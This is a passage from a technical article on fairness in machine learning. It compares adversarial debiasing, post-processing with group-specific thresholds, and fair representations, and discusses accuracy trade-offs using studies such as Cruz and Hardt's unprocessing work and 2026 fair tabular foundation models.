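| 0 | 1 | 2 |

When the model receives the protected attribute S as an input, the first reductions in its dependence on S cause almost no loss of accuracy. Without that input, even the first reductions lower accuracy considerably, because the model can achieve them only by adding noise or discarding information.

Real inputs usually contain more than one number, so a model without S can do better than in this example. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) characterises the best fair predictor when S is illegal to use or unknown at prediction time, but only for a binary S. Researchers had conjectured that such predictors rely on estimates of S from the other inputs, and a 2023 paper proved this for classification. A fair model can therefore still treat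 people according to their probable group when S is withheld.

### Why removal can seem to raise accuracy

In these calculations, debiasing never improves accuracy, because the unconstrained predictor is by definition the most accurate one for the given population. In some experiments, however, debiased networks were more accurate at detecting HIV from brain scans and at recognising digits after random colours replaced their typical ones.

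The Gaussian example shows how this can happen. Suppose Y = S + N in the training data, but S no longer affects the outcome in the test data, so Y = N. On the test data, the ordinary prediction, X, has an error of 1, and the debiased prediction, X − S, has an error of 0. The cost for the same two models is therefore −1 on the test data, compared with 1 on the original data.

Researchers often build test sets in which S no longer predicts the outcome, for example by matching the ages of patients and controls or by balancing outcomes across groups. If debiasing raises accuracy on such a set, the ordinary model was relying on information about S that is no longer predictive. Debiasing could still lower accuracy on data where S does predict the outcome. A hospital that expects the same mix of ages as in its training data therefore needs the result for unmatched patients, while one that expects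 a different mix learns more from the result for matched patients.

### Adjusting the outputs afterwards

Instead of training against an adversary, a lender can train an ordinary model and then set a separate approval threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed this for equalized odds in 2016.

The 2018 census counts allow a rough comparison even without the model's scores. Changing a random 8.7% of the ordinary model's positive predictions for men to negative, and a random 6.0% of its negative predictions for women to positive, makes both error rates equal for men and women and gives an accuracy of 83.6%. If the gaps may be as large as those the adversary left, this adjustment can reach 83.9%, compared with the adversary's 84.5%. Separate thresholds on the scores would normally do better than random changes, because they change borderline cases first, so the adversary's advantage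 of 0.6 points is small. However, choosing the percentages on the test data slightly overstates the adjustment's accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt (2023) ran a much larger comparison in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that earlier studies disadvantaged output adjustment in two ways. Those studies required it to equalize error rates exactly while other methods were only approximately fair, and they compared methods built on underlying models of different quality.

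To solve the second problem, Cruz and Hardt reverse the fairness adjustment, which they call unprocessing. They take a debiased model's scores and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. The result shows how good the scores are. Their full procedure has four steps:

1. Train 1,000 models on each dataset, from 20 combinations of ordinary and fairness methods with 50 random settings each.
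2. Unprocess them all and pick the one with the highest accuracy on validation data.
3. Adjust that model's thresholds to every permitted gap in error rates, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data, with bootstrap confidence intervals.

The main experiments used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each and four racial groups. On every task, the adjusted versions of that single model matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. Further tests brought the total to 11,000 models. There was reason to expect this result, because Hardt and colleagues had proved that adjusting a nearly optimal predictor gives a nearly optimal fair one.

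On three of the five tasks, however, a fairness method produced the model with the best scores. Some models trained with fairness methods also had higher test accuracy than ordinary models of the same type. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may be one reason, because one fairness method took about ten times as long to train. Such a difference in computing can also make debiasing appear to improve accuracy.

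The study included no adversarial method and used only tabular data. Its conclusions concern equalized odds rather than demographic parity. Group thresholds require each person's S when the decision is made, which many organisations do not have or may not use. They also require discrete groups. If S is age in years, a lender would instead need a threshold that varies continuously with age.

Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested an adversary in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*. As an alternative to joint training, they first train an ordinary model, then a second model, g, whose output g(X) corrects the first model's score. The second model is trained to defeat an adversary while keeping the predictions close to the original ones. This second stage does not use Y, and it needs S only for training. For linear regression with a convex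 fairness penalty, they prove that the two-stage method and joint training give the same model.

They compared the methods with boosted decision trees at approximate demographic parity, using 50 random seeds and five-fold cross-validation.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Trained against an adversary | Corrected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 70.55% | 69.80% | 69.77% |
| Adult | 80.36% | 78.02% | 77.95% |
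| COMPAS | 66.29% | 65.88% | 65.84% |

The two fair methods performed nearly identically, but the table is weaker evidence of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fair. On the German data, both fair models were slightly less accurate than always predicting good credit, which is right 70% of the time. On Adult, where a constant guess is right about 76% of the time, enforcing parity removed more than half of the ordinary model's gain over that guess. The ordinary model had labelled almost no women as high earners.

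The confidence intervals, mostly below a tenth of a point, describe the average over many splits of the same records and give little information about results for new people. Cruz and Hardt refused to use two of these three datasets. The German data cover only 1,000 people from the 1970s and do not record sex reliably, and other researchers had found measurement bias in COMPAS.

### The case for a fair representation

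These results weaken the case for adversarial training when one organisation makes one kind of decision from tabular data and knows everyone's S, but they are less informative about other situations. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) points out that most output-adjustment methods either need the protected attribute for each new person or work only with certain kinds of model. An encoder can work without the attribute after training. Images and text are also largely untested, because Cruz and Hardt's result depends on an ordinary model whose scores are already close to optimal.

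The main argument for a representation is still that it can be reused, whereas output adjustment has to be redone for each new task, using that task's own data on S. Sadeghi and colleagues consider an organisation that has to release data before anyone knows what task it will be used for. They propose keeping Z as dependent as possible on the whole input X, instead of on a particular target Y.

In theory, requiring Z to be independent of S lowers accuracy on a single task no more than requiring only the prediction to be independent of S, because the best fair prediction can itself serve as the representation. An additional accuracy loss appears when Z has to support many tasks, because it must then retain everything useful for each of them while hiding S from every possible attacker. Measuring that loss requires testing accuracy on several tasks not used to train the encoder, which few of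 the benchmarks do.

### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

In recent benchmarks, the measured loss also depends on the choice of metric. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports that on the Adult data, adversarial debiasing was about 1.5 points less accurate than the best penalty (81.6% against 83.0%), but its AUC was almost 8 points lower (83.1% against 90.8%). Accuracy depends on a single cut-off and AUC does not, so a lender that changes its cut-off from month to month would lose more predictive performance than the accuracy figures suggest.

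*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of adversarial training. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on a huge number of tables. Given labelled examples from a new table, it predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training. The researchers added gradient reversal to the pretraining. For each artificial table, they picked a random column as S, so that the network would learn to hide whichever attribute a user later specifies.

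They evaluated the network on 120 tasks from US census surveys, combining five targets, three protected attributes (gender, race and age) and eight states. Compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, fairness gaps were 32–75% smaller and accuracy was 2–11% lower, depending on λ. The network was deliberately small, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. It was also fairer than an ordinary network of the same design from early in training onward.

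The published trade-off curves include several checkpoints from each training run. The best of these look better than the final models, but as Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge, a user would need validation data to find them. Their reported 32–75% improvement is based on the final checkpoints, so it is the safer figure.

The group also trained new attackers on the representations for three of the tasks, which predict income in Alabama with gender, race or age as S. Averaged over the three attributes, attackers predicted S with an AUC of 0.783 from the raw inputs and 0.542, close to guessing, from the debiased representation with λ = 25. The AUC for predicting the target fell only from 0.834 to 0.805 with λ = 0.7. Because these two results come from different models, they do not show that one representation both hid the attribute and kept the useful information.

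Results were weaker for age. On the Alabama task with age as S, older methods that retrain a model under fairness constraints gave better trade-offs than the foundation model for equalized odds and equality of opportunity. The foundation model remained competitive only on demographic parity. Its training divides every continuous attribute into groups before the adversary predicts it, so even this benchmark does not measure the accuracy lost by removing age in years.
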